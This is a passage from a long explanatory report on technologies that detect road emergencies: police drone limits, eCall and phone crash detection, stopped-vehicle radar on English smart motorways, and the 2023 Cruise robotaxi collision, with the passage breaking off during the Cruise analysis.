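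The FAA's waiver requires visibility of at least three miles and keeps the drone at least 500 feet below any cloud, so a drone at 200 feet needs a cloud base of at least 700 feet. These limits rule out flying in fog, when drivers run into wrecks they cannot see. A view from above might be most useful then, although an ordinary camera would show little. Skydio's docked drones can fly in moderate rain and in winds of up to 28 mph, according to DroneXL, but a winter storm can easily exceed those limits.

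The radio link can also fail. CJTTEC warns that dense wireless networks in cities interfere with the connection between a drone and its controller. A docked drone has emergency landing zones programmed in advance, so it can avoid a crash if it loses the link, but the police lose the video. If a pilot has just told officers that a suspect is behind a house, they may keep relying on that after the suspect has moved. Part of Montgomery County lies in the restricted airspace around Washington, where the police must renew their clearance every two hours.

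A drone that fails above a road or a crowd can injure someone. Even if it hits nobody, it could make a driver on a live motorway swerve. For flights over people that are not life-saving emergencies, the FAA requires either a drone that meets its safety categories or, for all but the lightest models, a parachute. The FAA notes in its guidance that not every call is life-threatening, so a force that sends drones to every call should consider having such a drone or a parachute.

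The most serious risk is a collision with an aircraft. In August 2021, a York Regional Police drone was hovering near Buttonville airport, outside Toronto, when a small Cessna hit it as the plane came in to land. The Cessna was damaged but landed safely, and nobody was hurt. Police had sent the drone to a nearby operation, rather than launching it from a fixed site to answer an emergency call, and it had an observer on the ground. Canada's Transportation Safety Board found that the drone's pilot was probably too busy to watch the sky properly and that the observer had not been trained for the task. The accident gives reason to doubt that observers were ever a very strong safeguard, and to want equipment that detects other aircraft, which most American police applicants do not have.

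Crash scenes carry a particular risk of collision because ambulance helicopters land at them. A helicopter descending to a motorway passes through the lowest 200 feet, where shielded drone flights rely on there being no other aircraft. The drone's pilot has to move the drone away in time, and should get warning of the helicopter from both the dispatcher and the ADS-B receiver.

Nobody can yet calculate a reliable accident rate for these programmes from public records, because the FAA requires police to report incidents but not regular flight totals. The City of Bloomington, in Minnesota, reported no crashes, malfunctions or property damage in a trial in which drones responded to 396 calls. That is reassuring but not strong evidence, because even if drones crashed on average once in 132 flights, there would still be about a one in 20 chance of completing 396 flights without a crash. At that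 rate, Montgomery, with 700 flights a month, would have about five crashes a month.

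## Cars and phones that call for help after a crash

Police drones depend on somebody calling for help. eCall, a system built into cars and vans, can call automatically after a crash. The European Union has required it in every newly approved type of car and van since 31 March 2018. Many phones and watches can also call for help after a crash. Mesimäki, Sintonen and colleagues (2026), in *Impacts of the eCall System in Finland*, estimate that eCall's automatic calls saved one life in Finland between 2019 and 2023. They found no earlier study of the system's actual effects in any country.

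### From the trigger to the responders

A crash hard enough to fire an airbag normally triggers eCall. Anyone in the car can also trigger it by pressing an SOS button, usually near the rear-view mirror. According to *Spoiler Alert*, Reed's 2025 review for the RAC Foundation, the car's built-in modem then dials 112, the European emergency number, and sends a message called the *minimum set of data*. The message can hold only 140 bytes, about as much as a text message. It contains the time, the vehicle identification number, the last three positions, the direction of travel and the number of fastened seat belts. The direction matters on a motorway because a crew that joins the wrong carriageway has to drive to the next junction and back.

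The data travel as sound over the same line as the voice call, so the operator has to wait for them to arrive before speaking to the people in the car. The operator then asks what has happened. If nobody answers, Finnish operators pass the case on, and the rescue service sends a unit unless it can confirm that there is no emergency. The operators interviewed for the Finnish study had no settled rule on how long to keep trying before passing the case on. They valued the data most when the caller could not speak or did not know where they were. The data also show whether the car is electric, which fire crews want to know before they cut into it.

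In Britain the telecoms company BT answers all emergency calls. More than 95 per cent of the eCalls it connects go to the police, who also get the calls where BT cannot tell which service the caller needs. Only the police can look up a vehicle from its identification number, so when BT connects an eCall to the fire or ambulance service, someone has to read the 17-character number to the police over the phone.

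Some manufacturers send their cars' calls first to a service centre, where staff speak to the driver and contact the emergency operators only if they think it necessary. According to BAPCO, the British association for public safety communications, a car with a manufacturer's system could be tracked because its connection is always live, whereas the public system stays dormant until a crash.

A European standard requires service centres to pass on the data electronically, but in Britain the centres' staff still read the message aloud to BT. In Finland most of the data never reach the emergency operators' computers. For 97.6 per cent of calls from service centres, the records do not show whether a crash or a button triggered the call. If BT has no number for the car, it passes on the service centre's number, and responders may mistake the centre's location for the crash site.

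### One life in five years

Mesimäki and colleagues studied records of 81,200 road incidents reported to Finland's emergency operators between April 2021 and September 2025, of which 19,886 involved an eCall. They matched these with rescue service statistics for 2019 to 2023 and used investigators' reports on fatal crashes. They also interviewed five emergency operators and four rescue workers.

They reasoned that an automatic call could save a life only if the crash was serious and nobody else would have reported it for at least five minutes. They excluded calls made by pressing a button, because a person who can press a button can usually telephone. Their estimate covers only the public system and has five steps.

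| Step | How they got the figure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes reported automatically that needed a response | Emergency operators' records | 751 |
| Crashes with a serious injury or a death | 4.5% and 1.0% of the 751 | 34 and 7.5 |
| Next caller at least five minutes later | 8% of each | 2.7 and 0.6 |
| People seriously injured in those crashes | Average numbers per crash | 2.9 |
| People who would otherwise have died | 36% of the 2.9 | 1.0 |

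The 8 per cent comes from 251 injury crashes in which somebody else called after the car did, so it is based on about 20 slow reports. The last step is the weakest, because it uses the share of Finnish road deaths that are not immediate, 36 per cent, in place of the share of badly injured survivors who would have died if help had come later. The true share could easily be much lower.

Another choice probably makes the estimate too low. The researchers could measure the delay only where a second call came in, and their figures imply that there was no second call in about 78 of the matched injury crashes. In some of these, passers-by presumably saw that help was already there. In others, perhaps nobody else saw the crash, which is the situation eCall is meant for. Calls through service centres could also raise the total, to at most 1.8 lives. "About one" is a reasonable summary if it is read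 as a rough estimate.

The number is small partly because people call quickly themselves. Of the fatal crashes that eCall did not report, bystanders or occupants reported 85 per cent within five minutes, though this figure is approximate because investigators often round the time of a crash. Another reason is that only about 8 per cent of Finnish cars had eCall in 2022. Automatic calls reported 35 crashes in 2019 and 329 in 2023.

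Averages like these obscure the rare crash that nobody sees. In March 2023 a car left a slip road near Cardiff at about two in the morning and stopped among trees. Searchers took 46 hours to find it, with three people dead and two seriously injured. Later that year a car carrying four young men overturned into a flooded ditch in north Wales, where it lay for two days. Both cars dated from 2016 and had no eCall. Reed does not claim that eCall would have saved anyone. But it would surely have led rescuers to the two survivors near Cardiff much sooner, a benefit that a count of lives saved does not include.

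### The older forecasts and the next ten years

Researchers expected much more of eCall before it became compulsory. For a Finnish study published in 2009, doctors reviewed road deaths from 2001 to 2003. The study concluded that eCall would very probably have prevented 3.6 per cent of them, or 4 to 8 per cent if less certain cases are included. The European Commission has estimated a 4 per cent cut in deaths, and a French study 2.7 per cent.

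One life in five years is compatible with these forecasts, because they assumed that all or nearly all cars would have the system. In 44 of the 739 fatal car and van crashes in the new Finnish data, or 6 per cent, the emergency call was late and a victim did not die at once. With eCall in 8 per cent of cars, only three or four of those 44 crashes would have involved a car that could call, and some of the victims would have died anyway. The old forecasts therefore remain plausible for a country where every car has eCall, though 6 per cent is closer to an upper limit than to a likely result.

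eCall will spread slowly in Finland, because new cars replace only about 3 per cent of the fleet each year. Mesimäki and colleagues expect the share of cars and vans with working eCall to rise from 12.5 per cent in 2025 to 23 per cent in 2029, then fall to 14 per cent in 2030, when the old mobile networks close. By 2035 it should reach 27 per cent. At those rates, eCall would save about ten lives between 2019 and 2035 and turn about 13 serious injuries into slight ones. The injury figure is little more than an assumption, taken from the middle of a range in older studies.

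eCall is more common in Britain. Highways News' *New research finds eCall in over 99.5% of new cars* reports that 31 per cent of cars and vans have it, and projects that more than half of cars will by July 2028. A British version of the Finnish study would have far more crashes to analyse.

### A hundred calls

Finnish operators classed 80.6 per cent of eCalls as unnecessary, including 55.3 per cent of automatic calls and 94.0 per cent of those made by pressing the button. By the researchers' count, 2,905 of the 19,886 calls (14.6 per cent) were automatic. This share cannot be worked out from the other percentages because the records do not show what triggered some of the calls. The table below gives approximate figures per 100 calls, rounded so that the rows and columns add up.

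| Trigger | Calls | Real | Unnecessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | 15 | 7 | 8 |
| Button | 70 | 4 | 66 |
| Not recorded | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| All | 100 | 20 | 80 |

A call counts as "real" here if the operators treated it as an emergency, even if nobody was hurt. Nobody was hurt in 45 per cent of the automatically reported crashes that the researchers matched with rescue records. In interviews, rescue workers said that almost all the eCalls they had attended were unnecessary, so the operators may have classified too many calls as real.

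Service centres supply eight of the 100 calls. Only 1.9 per cent of the calls they pass on are unnecessary, compared with 87.6 per cent of the calls that come straight from cars. The 1.9 per cent is measured after the centres have filtered their calls, so it does not show that their customers press the button by mistake less often. If the centres receive the same mix of calls as the public system, they take about 64 calls, pass on eight and drop 56. It is unknown how many of the 56 were real. A real call dropped by a service centre is a missed detection, and it would not appear in the emergency operators' records.

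Filtering also takes time. The Finnish operators said that calls from service centres sometimes arrived when a rescue was already under way, and they then had to work out whether the call concerned the same crash. The study does not measure the delay, although the choice between the two systems depends on it. A two-minute delay at a service centre would matter little to a driver whom nobody would otherwise find before morning, and if a driver is bleeding heavily beside a busy road, a passer-by will probably have called already.

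The benefit of filtering is easier to estimate. An unnecessary eCall took Finnish operators 40 seconds on average, while a real one led to just over eight minutes of calls. The 80 unnecessary calls therefore took 53 minutes in total, and the 20 real ones took two and three-quarter hours. Nationwide, unnecessary calls take up about 40 hours a year. That is a minor burden, and the operators did not yet call it a problem. Sending a fire engine to a false alarm is more serious. One crew searched a busy city street for a car that was driving normally, and every fast drive to a false alarm puts other road users at some risk.

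As a compromise, emergency operators could take automatic calls directly and send only button presses through a filter. Based on the figures in the table, this would remove up to 66 of the 80 false alarms and delay only four real calls. Button calls are usually the least urgent, since 89 per cent of the matched crashes reported that way injured nobody. But a driver who pressed the button during a heart attack would lose time, so the filter would have to be quick. The researchers recommend studying the costs and benefits of a Finnish filtering service.

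### Buttons, batteries and unused data

The British figures are a little better. More than 85 per cent of eCalls there come from the button. BT does not connect about three-quarters of those calls and a third of the automatic ones. The RAC Foundation's *Two thirds of eCall activations are false alarms* (2025) takes its title from the combined rate. Britain counts a call as false only if BT does not connect it to an emergency service. BT passes many silent calls to the police, so the true share of false alarms is probably higher.

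Reed lists the causes of false calls. Children play with the emergency button, drivers of hire cars press it to see what it does, and dealers demonstrate it to customers. In Ireland, a cluster on a map of button presses turned out to be a car dealership. Flat batteries, water and the scrapping of old cars can set off calls from empty cars, and Finnish operators have had calls from parked cars disturbed by snowploughs.

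Car design is partly to blame for accidental emergency calls. The 2023 owner's manual for the Vauxhall Corsa, one of Britain's best-selling cars, tells owners of some versions that they can change their privacy settings by pressing the breakdown and SOS buttons together. An owner who presses the SOS button slightly too early may call an emergency operator by mistake. Several other Vauxhall and Peugeot models use the same button combination.

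The Finnish data also show that some car models called unusually often. In one model year of one model, 695 cars made 398 calls in less than four and a half years. The researchers had removed the identification numbers to protect privacy, so they could not tell whether many owners had pressed the button or a few faulty cars had called repeatedly. Manufacturers could start with the 88 models that had both a high rate of calls and a high share of unnecessary ones.

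The people who receive the calls get little preparation for them. Reed surveyed staff in British emergency control rooms, and only nine of about 1,100 people replied. Two of the nine had had any training on eCall or similar alerts, and five said the data did not appear on their screens. These replies are anecdotal, but they fit what BT told Reed about its own system, which it built for an earlier kind of car alarm and which passes on only part of the message. A replacement that can carry the whole message is ready, but the emergency services have no date for switching over.

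Britain also discards most of the information. Emergency services can see the data for 30 minutes, and BT deletes the original message after three months. Nobody analyses the messages beyond monthly totals. Ireland, where BT runs the same service, has kept anonymised records since 2018, and researchers used them to find the dealership. National Highways, which could close a lane around a wreck, does not receive eCalls directly and relies partly on roadside radar to find wrecks.

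### When the old networks close

Older eCall units can use only 2G and 3G mobile networks, which operators are shutting down to make room for 4G and 5G. A car with an older unit cannot call for help once the networks it uses are shut down. From January 2027, new cars in the EU must have *next-generation eCall*, which works over 4G and 5G, sends data faster and could eventually carry video.

An estimated 64 million vehicles already on the road could lose eCall as 2G and 3G networks close, according to the European Commission's *EU study informs of eCall service gaps as 2G/3G networks shut down* (2026). The study forecasts that no add-on device will replace eCall before 2030 and recommends that each country keep at least one older network running until then. *112 Day 2026* (2026), from EENA, the European association for emergency numbers, goes further and calls for delaying the closures until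 emergency calls over 4G and 5G work reliably for everyone.

Germany's move to next-generation eCall has gone fairly smoothly so far. Mobile Europe's *German operators switch on next generation eCall for cars* reports that all three operators it names run the new system alongside the old one, and that calls fall back to 2G where a car or call centre is not ready. In Britain, the government's guidance, *Next Generation eCall in cars and light commercial vehicles* (2026), warns that the new system may not work before 31 March 2027 and that drivers should not rely on it until then. A crash this winter may therefore trigger an automatic call from a 2019 car but not from a 2026 model. Up to four million older cars and vans could lose eCall when Britain closes its 2G networks in 2029 and 2030.

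*Risk analysis of eCall systems 2028*, by the Swedish government agency Transport Analysis, estimates that about 800,000 Swedish vehicles will have eCall units that don't work after 2028, and that working units would have prevented one to four deaths and 10 to 32 serious injuries over five years. The same rate across 64 million vehicles would mean very roughly 80 to 310 deaths, and perhaps more, because Swedish roads are unusually safe. But the calculation assumes that eCall is as effective as the old forecasts predicted. The agency also compared response times and found no clear advantage for crashes that cars reported automatically.

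### How a phone recognises a crash

A car's electronics register when its airbag fires, but a phone has to detect a crash from indirect signs by combining data from several sensors. The accelerometer measures the jolt, and the gyroscope shows whether the phone is spinning. Satellite positioning gives the speed before and after, and the microphone picks up the noise of the impact. Apple's phones can also sense the change in air pressure when airbags inflate.

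A violent jolt and a sudden change of speed suggest a crash only when they occur together, since dropping a phone on a stone floor can also jolt it violently and hard braking can also change its speed. Apple says it designed its crash detection feature for severe crashes, such as frontal, side and rear-end collisions and rollovers. When the phone detects a crash, it sounds an alarm and checks whether its owner is all right. If the owner doesn't respond, it calls the emergency number and gives its location.

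Phones can register a skier's fall as a car crash. A fall at speed produces a jolt, a tumble and a sudden stop, much as a rolling car does, and the skier may not feel the phone buzzing under a thick jacket before it calls for help. Apple introduced crash detection in September 2022. In January 2023 the emergency centre in Summit County, a Colorado ski area, received about 185 automatic crash calls in ten days. Apple adjusted the software twice that winter, but it does not appear to have published a false alarm rate from before or after the changes, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge.

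The feature has since spread. Apple includes it in every iPhone from the iPhone 14 on and in recent watches, one of which can call by satellite. Google's Pixel phones, Garmin watches and some dashcams also have versions. False calls have continued in new places. At the Download music festival in England in 2025, energetic dancing set off smartwatches, and the local press reported about 700 false emergency calls.

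Some false emergency calls from phones have causes other than crash detection. In May 2026, police in Derbyshire searched fields for an 81-year-old woman whose phone had called them while she rode a mobility scooter over bumpy grass. The police compared the call to a pocket dial. Highways News' *One life saved, one wasted call-out* says the phone's "emergency SOS" function made the call, although it presents the incident as a drawback of crash detection. Pressing the buttons on the side of a phone can start that function, so a better crash sensor might not have prevented the call.

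### Rescues, and a call that nobody answered in person

In June 2025 Natalia Sidorska lost control of her car on Horseshoe Pass in north Wales and went 330 feet down the mountainside. She got out moments before the car burst into flames. Her iPhone had already called for help, and mountain rescuers and firefighters reached her 20 minutes later, according to AppleInsider's *iPhone Crash Detection saved the day after driver's 330ft mountain drop*. *iPhone 14 Crash Detection Saves Driver After 400-Foot Cliff Drop* (DeMattia, 2023) describes a similar case on Mount Wilson in California. One of the Finnish rescue workers recalled a motorcyclist who lay helpless off the road until an iPhone's alert led the crew to the spot. Motorcycles do not have eCall, so a phone can provide an automatic alert that the vehicle cannot.

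These cases show that phones can alert rescuers to people whom nobody else would have seen. They don't establish how often this happens, because news outlets rarely report when a phone fails to call for help after a crash.

Police may not send help even when a phone reports a crash correctly. On 18 May 2023 George Dillon, who was 19, hit a tree on a country lane near Romsey in Hampshire. *George Dillion* (Charles, 2024), the coroner's report, which misspells his name in the title, gives the times. At 22.26 his iPhone called the police, reported a serious crash and gave an accurate location. The operator heard no voices or sounds of distress. A call back went to voicemail, so a supervisor asked the intelligence team to find out whose phone it was. By 22.43 they had found nothing. The police had still not sent a car when a member of the public reported the crash at 22.45, 19 minutes after the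 iPhone's call.

A faster response would not have saved Dillon, whose injuries were unsurvivable, but it might save another driver. The failure resembles the one in Huntington Park, where a patrol robot's emergency button called the wrong people, but Hampshire police did receive the call and did not trust it. The force told the coroner that false calls from phones and watches were common and the locations often unreliable, so it did not routinely send officers without other evidence. It has since changed its procedures.

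The police had some of that other evidence. A silent call from a festival field probably comes from a phone in a dancer's pocket. A crash is much more likely if the phone is lying still beside a rural road at night and nobody answers when the police ring back. An operator can check the location on a map in seconds, so a rule to send a car in the second case but not the first would take few resources.

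In September 2024 the National Police Chiefs' Council (2024) told the coroner that it was setting up a group to agree a national position on calls from cars, phones and watches, and that it would work "in fast time". Nearly a year later, Reed found that a working group of the committee that oversees British emergency calls had started reviewing the risks and benefits of accepting alerts from phones and watches.

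## Detecting stopped vehicles on English motorways

A car that runs out of fuel in a motorway lane does not set off eCall or a phone's crash detection, because it has not crashed. On most English motorways the driver can pull onto the hard shoulder, a strip beside the lanes that is normally clear of traffic. About 277 miles of motorway have no hard shoulder because it has been made a permanent traffic lane. On these *all lane running* roads, a type of smart motorway, a driver in trouble has to reach a large lay-by called an emergency area or stop in a live lane.

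Traffic at 70 mph covers 31 metres a second, so a driver who realises late that the car ahead has stopped has little time to brake or change lanes. In June 2019, Jason Mercer and Alexandru Murgeanu stopped on the M1 near Sheffield after a minor collision, and a lorry ran into their cars and killed them both.

Between 2010 and 2012, the government's roads agency found that removing the shoulder would increase the risk from stopped vehicles in off-peak traffic. In heavy traffic, a queue soon forms behind a stopped car, and older roadside sensors detect it and lower the speed limit. On a quiet road, there may be no queue to detect.

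### From the radar to the red X

National Highways had installed radar on all these roads by September 2022. The *First Annual Assessment of safety performance on the strategic road network* (2022), by National Highways' regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, explains how the radar works.

The radar tracks moving vehicles and sends an alert to a control room when one stops in a lane or an emergency area. When a vehicle stops in a live lane, the system also automatically displays "report of obstruction" on two signs upstream. An operator then checks the scene by camera, closes the lane with a red X and sends traffic officers. The system suppresses alerts when traffic slows to 40 mph or less, because a queue could otherwise produce hundreds of them.

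National Highways set numerical requirements for nearly every step.

| Step | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Radar covers the lanes and emergency areas | at least 95% |
| Radar detects a stopped vehicle | at least 80% of stops |
| False alarms | under 15% of alerts |
| Time from stop to alert | no more than 20 seconds |
| Operator classifies the alert | within 90 seconds, 95% of the time |
| Radar is working | 98% of the time |
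| Signs, signals and cameras are working | 95% of the time |
| Traffic officer arrives, where emergency areas are over a mile apart | 10 minutes on average |

These figures partly reflect what the radar could do at the time. National Highways told the regulator that a higher detection rate would have meant slower alerts, presumably because the radar would need longer to confirm that a vehicle had stopped. Using its own risk model, National Highways estimated that a system meeting the main requirements would cut the risk from a vehicle stopped in a live lane by 51.8 per cent. The regulator asked whether a stricter standard, such as 90 per cent detection, would cut the risk further. National Highways said it had considered this during the trials but provided no evidence of its conclusions.

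### Failure in 2022 and the repair

The first tests covered 17 stretches of motorway, which National Highways calls schemes. No region met the requirements for detection or false alarms, and only the North West met the speed requirement. The table compares those results with the next year's, from the Office of Rail and Road's *Second annual assessment of safety performance on the strategic road network*.

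| Region | Detected, 2022 | Detected, 2023 | False alarms, 2022 | False alarms, 2023 | Seconds to alert, 2022 | Seconds to alert, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| East | 78% | 93% | 67% | 3% | 43 | 11 |
| North West | 74% | 87% | 71% | 4% | 16 | 15 |
| Midlands | 60% | 88% | 84% | 8% | 57 | 14 |
| South East | 73% | 91% | 64% | 4% | 46 | 9 |
| Yorkshire and North East | 80% | 76% | 70% | 13% | 65 | 10 |
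| National | 68% | 89% | 75% | 6% | 48 | 12 |

(Yorkshire and North East's 80 per cent in 2022 was 79.6 before rounding, so it narrowly failed.)

In 2022, three in four alerts were false alarms. Some came from real vehicles that needed no response because they had stopped in a queue or soon drove off. A false alarm could still cause signs to warn drivers of an obstruction, and drivers learn to ignore such signs if the road ahead is usually clear.

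The regulator called for urgent action, and National Highways promised to meet the requirements by the end of June 2023. It improved the radar software and filtered out repeated alerts from queues, first at three pilot sites and then, by 14 June, everywhere else.

National Highways also changed the test to exclude alerts from outside the radar's defined coverage area and alerts that the recorded video could not fully verify. The two years in the table are therefore not directly comparable, and some of the improvement may come from the new method. When the regulator challenged this, National Highways applied both methods to pilot-site data from before and after the repair, and performance improved under both. The regulator's staff also saw far fewer false alarms when they visited a control room. Performance clearly improved, but the exact size of the improvement across the country is unknown.

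Few of the police robot pilots could have led to this sequence of failure, deadline and repair. National Highways had set its targets in advance, so it could not call a 60 per cent detection rate a success, and an outside body published the failures region by region. Miami-Dade's patrol car pilot listed subjects to evaluate but appears to have had no published targets. The 95 per cent accuracy figure for Hangzhou's robots has no public definition. For the motorway radar, the definition of a false alarm is public, and Standards for Highways, which publishes the technical rules for these roads, has an annex on stopped vehicle detection.

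The motorway arrangement is not fully independent, because National Highways chose the requirements and carries out the tests. The regulator examines the data and asks questions. Without those questions, the change of method could have been mistaken for an improvement in the radar.

### The latest results

According to the Office of Rail and Road's *Fourth annual assessment of safety performance on the strategic road network* (2026), the system met all three main requirements nationally in 2025. The last column below combines the published figures to give the share of all stopped vehicles that the radar detected within 20 seconds.

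| Year | Schemes tested | Stopped vehicles | Detected | False alarms | Average seconds to alert | Detected within 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 21 | 564 | 89% | 6% | 12.2 | 82% |
| 2024 | 12 | 476 | 86% | 6% | 12.9 | 78% |
| 2025 | 25 | 926 | 85% | 5% | 16.2 | 75% |

The fall from 82 to 75 per cent is larger than chance would usually produce in samples of this size, although the tests covered a different set of roads each year. The regulator's 2022 requirements counted a stop as detected only if the system reported it "within the performance limits". If those limits include the 20 seconds, the system reached the pass mark in 2023 and has fallen just short of it since.

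Ames (2025), in *SVD performance worsening, new data suggests*, reported that a third of the schemes tested in 2024 had missed the detection target. In 2025, six of 25 schemes, about a quarter, missed it. One section of the M1 between junctions 13 and 16 has missed it three years running, with a detection rate of 76 per cent in 2025. National Highways blamed separate equipment faults for the section's first two failures, and has set up a group to investigate weak results at individual schemes.

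The regulator stopped publishing regional results in 2024, when roadworks left too few schemes to test, but figures for individual schemes show that Yorkshire and the North East, the worst region in 2023, has since overtaken the South East. The three schemes that made up Yorkshire and the North East in 2023 detected 91 per cent of stopped vehicles in 2025, while the South East's three fell from 91 to 81 per cent. The North West and the Midlands changed little. The samples are small, with only 64 stopped vehicles in the Yorkshire tests.

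At least one scheme was not close to its target in 2025, although the regulator took comfort that all the missed targets were "close to the target level". On the M1 between junctions 32 and 35a, past Sheffield, the average time to alert was 47.5 seconds. The radar detected 13 vehicles there, ten of them within 20 seconds. Even if each of those ten took the full 20 seconds, the other three must have averaged at least 139 seconds.

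### What the tests can miss

National Highways tests each scheme once a year by reviewing 24 hours of recorded video. Reviewers note every vehicle they see stop, then check whether the radar reported it. They also check each alert against the video.

The weakness is that a camera points in only one direction at a time. In 2023 the reviewers could not fully verify 85 per cent of alerts, often because the camera had turned towards the vehicle only after it stopped. Leaving these alerts out is sensible because operators turn cameras towards alerts, so counting them would skew the sample towards vehicles that the radar had already found. The Office of Rail and Road's *Annual assessment of safety performance on the strategic road network*, published in March 2025, reports that National Highways later examined unverified stops at some schemes and found similar detection rates. But a vehicle that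 neither the radar nor a camera picked up would not appear in that analysis either.

Only 112 of the 564 test stops in 2023 were in live lanes. The rest were in emergency areas, where stopping is safer. The radar detected 89 per cent of the vehicles in each location, but the live-lane sample was small enough that the true rate there could easily be a few points higher or lower.

A one-day test also provides little information about equipment breakdowns, which National Highways records separately. The radar was available 98.7 per cent of the time in 2025. The message signs, which give drivers their first warning, were available only about 90 per cent of the time and have missed their target in every assessment. Using two signs for each alert helps if they fail independently, since both would then be out only about 1 per cent of the time, but a power cut can disable both at once.

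In June 2025, a power failure on the M25 affected the radar, signs, signals and cameras along 1.3 kilometres of road for more than 33 hours. National Highways lowered speeds and sent patrols. GB News' *Tech failures on major motorways caused huge delays last year* reports a 28-day failure of safety systems on the M62. Such long failures are rare. There were 266 outages on all-lane-running motorways in 2024. Half lasted less than about four hours, and many had little or no effect on drivers.

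National Highways is supposed to take no more than 48 hours to fix faults that limit the service. According to data it gave the regulator in 2023, it fixed only 65 per cent of radar faults in that time, and the average radar fault lasted 5.3 days.

Operators were also slow, partly because of false alarms. Between April and August 2022 they classified fewer than 70 per cent of alerts within 90 seconds, against a requirement of 95 per cent. The lane stays open until an operator closes it, so the regulator seems too generous in considering this less critical than the radar's own performance. If a hypothetical ten vehicles a minute use the lane at night, the radar takes 20 seconds and the operator takes 90, about 18 vehicles will approach the stopped car before the red X appears, and their drivers will have had at most a general warning of an obstruction.

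Traffic officers took an average of 8 minutes 38 seconds to arrive in December 2025, well within their target. But three-quarters of the stops in one National Highways study lasted five minutes or less, so the signs have to provide most of the protection, and they work only if drivers obey them. In 2025, 19,129 drivers were caught in closed lanes, according to *Drivers pay over £5,000 a day in fines for ignoring red X* (Jervis, 2026). Enforcement may now be weaker because the speed camera fault has put 154 motorway cameras out of use.

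### Whether detection makes up for the missing shoulder

Claire Mercer, Jason Mercer's widow, campaigns for the return of the hard shoulder. In April 2023 the government cancelled all new smart motorways, citing cost and drivers' lack of confidence, but it kept the existing ones. By March 2025 National Highways had added 151 emergency areas. In its final progress report on the government's safety plan, National Highways also lists more than 700 new signs showing the distance to the next place to stop, and cameras upgraded to catch drivers who ignore a red X.

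The casualty figures give some support to both sides. For 2016 to 2020, National Highways found lower rates of death and serious injury on smart motorways than on conventional ones, but a higher risk of a live-lane collision with a stopped vehicle where there was no permanent hard shoulder. Its *2024 Road safety performance overview* still finds that no type of motorway has both the lowest rate of deaths and serious injuries and the lowest rate of injury collisions.

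These findings are compatible because variable speed limits may prevent collisions between moving vehicles, while the loss of the shoulder causes more collisions with stopped ones. The comparison is also imperfect because smart motorways tend to be busy, and slower traffic may make crashes less severe whatever the layout. A better method is to estimate what would have happened on the same road without the conversion, which the regulator considers in some ways stronger evidence.

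The dispute depends partly on whose risk one counts. After the 2023 software repair, National Highways raised its estimate of radar's risk reduction to 60.5 per cent, which leaves about 40 per cent of the original danger. For a driver stuck in a live lane, radar makes up for the missing hard shoulder only if a live lane without radar is no more than two and a half times as dangerous as a hard shoulder, and it is probably far more dangerous than that.

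The answer is less clear for all stopped drivers taken together. In National Highways' 2023 samples, only about one stop in seven was in a live lane. If emergency areas carried no risk, which is too generous an assumption, the radar would make up for the missing hard shoulder unless stopping in a live lane without radar was more than about 18 times as dangerous as stopping on a hard shoulder. Nobody seems to have published a reliable figure for that ratio. The 60.5 per cent figure comes from a model rather than a count of collisions, and repeating the calculation with 2024 data gave 57.8 per cent.

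Critics also doubt that the technology will get much better. Using figures that Mercer obtained through a freedom of information request, Ames (2026) reported in *National Highways bins smart motorway camera upgrade* that National Highways plans to spend about £309 million on renewing roadside technology on smart motorways, including £46 million on cameras. It has no plans to add new technology in the current five-year investment period. Renewal might still help, because the system's signs are out of action a tenth of the time.

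A count of collisions before and after the changes would be more convincing than the model, but it will take years. An evaluation of ten extra emergency areas on the M25 was inconclusive. More stops in live lanes are now recorded than before National Highways built the 151 new emergency areas, which were meant to reduce them. National Highways suggests that better monitoring may be finding more of the stops. The regulator wants a robust explanation for the increase, and does not expect firm conclusions about the safety plan before 2028.

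## Helping the injured and the Cruise collision of 2023

A stationary car in a traffic lane is dangerous, so designers program driverless cars to pull over when something goes wrong. On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty robotaxi in San Francisco pulled over with a woman trapped underneath it and dragged her 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries. The car belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM).

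Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine how the company had dealt with regulators. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines their findings into one timeline, which is the source of most of the details below. Both reports need some caution, because Quinn Emanuel's clients include both Cruise and GM, as the law professor Bryant Walker Smith (2024) pointed out, and parts of Exponent's published report are redacted.

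### Nine seconds

The robotaxi was waiting at a red light in the lane next to the kerb, beside a Nissan with a human driver. After the light turned green, the woman began to cross on the far side of the junction, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. Times in the table are in seconds after the robotaxi hit her.

| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman steps onto the crossing. The robotaxi is doing 5.5 mph |
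| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane. It has reached 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocks her way |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking |
| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software orders it to brake and steer, at 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| +0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
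| +1.78 | It stops |
| +1.83 | It moves off again, dragging her at up to 7.7 mph |
| +8.8 | It stops for good, with a rear tyre on her leg |

The robotaxi accelerated the whole time the pedestrian was walking through its lane, because its software predicted, correctly, that she would be out of the lane before it arrived. But California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk, and Koopman thinks the car may have broken that law. The extra speed also left less time to react to anything unexpected.

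The software was tracking both the woman and the Nissan, and their predicted paths were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for that possibility. After the Nissan hit her, the software mostly lost track of her. When she came into the Cruise car's lane, it detected an obstacle but did not reliably identify her as a person. If the car had braked immediately, it would not have hit her. The software ordered braking half a second later, and the car had slowed by only 0.5 mph when it hit her.

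No human driver could have reacted in that half second, but one might have braked two seconds earlier, when the Nissan hit somebody in the next lane. The robotaxi was then about 23 metres from where it hit her. A driver who took a second and a half to react and then braked hard would have stopped in about 16 metres. Exponent accepted that at least some drivers would have braked or swerved. Cruise's claim that the human driving the Nissan caused the collision is true but incomplete, because a robotaxi has to cope with other people's bad driving.

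### Why pulling over injured her further

The car stopped for a twentieth of a second. Its collision detector had wrongly recorded a side impact, and its software had no record of a person underneath, so it began to pull over to reach a *minimal risk condition*, a stable stop meant to reduce the risk of another crash. It did not need to pull over. Electrek (2024) reported that the car was already in the lane next to the kerb, but a location error kept it from detecting this.

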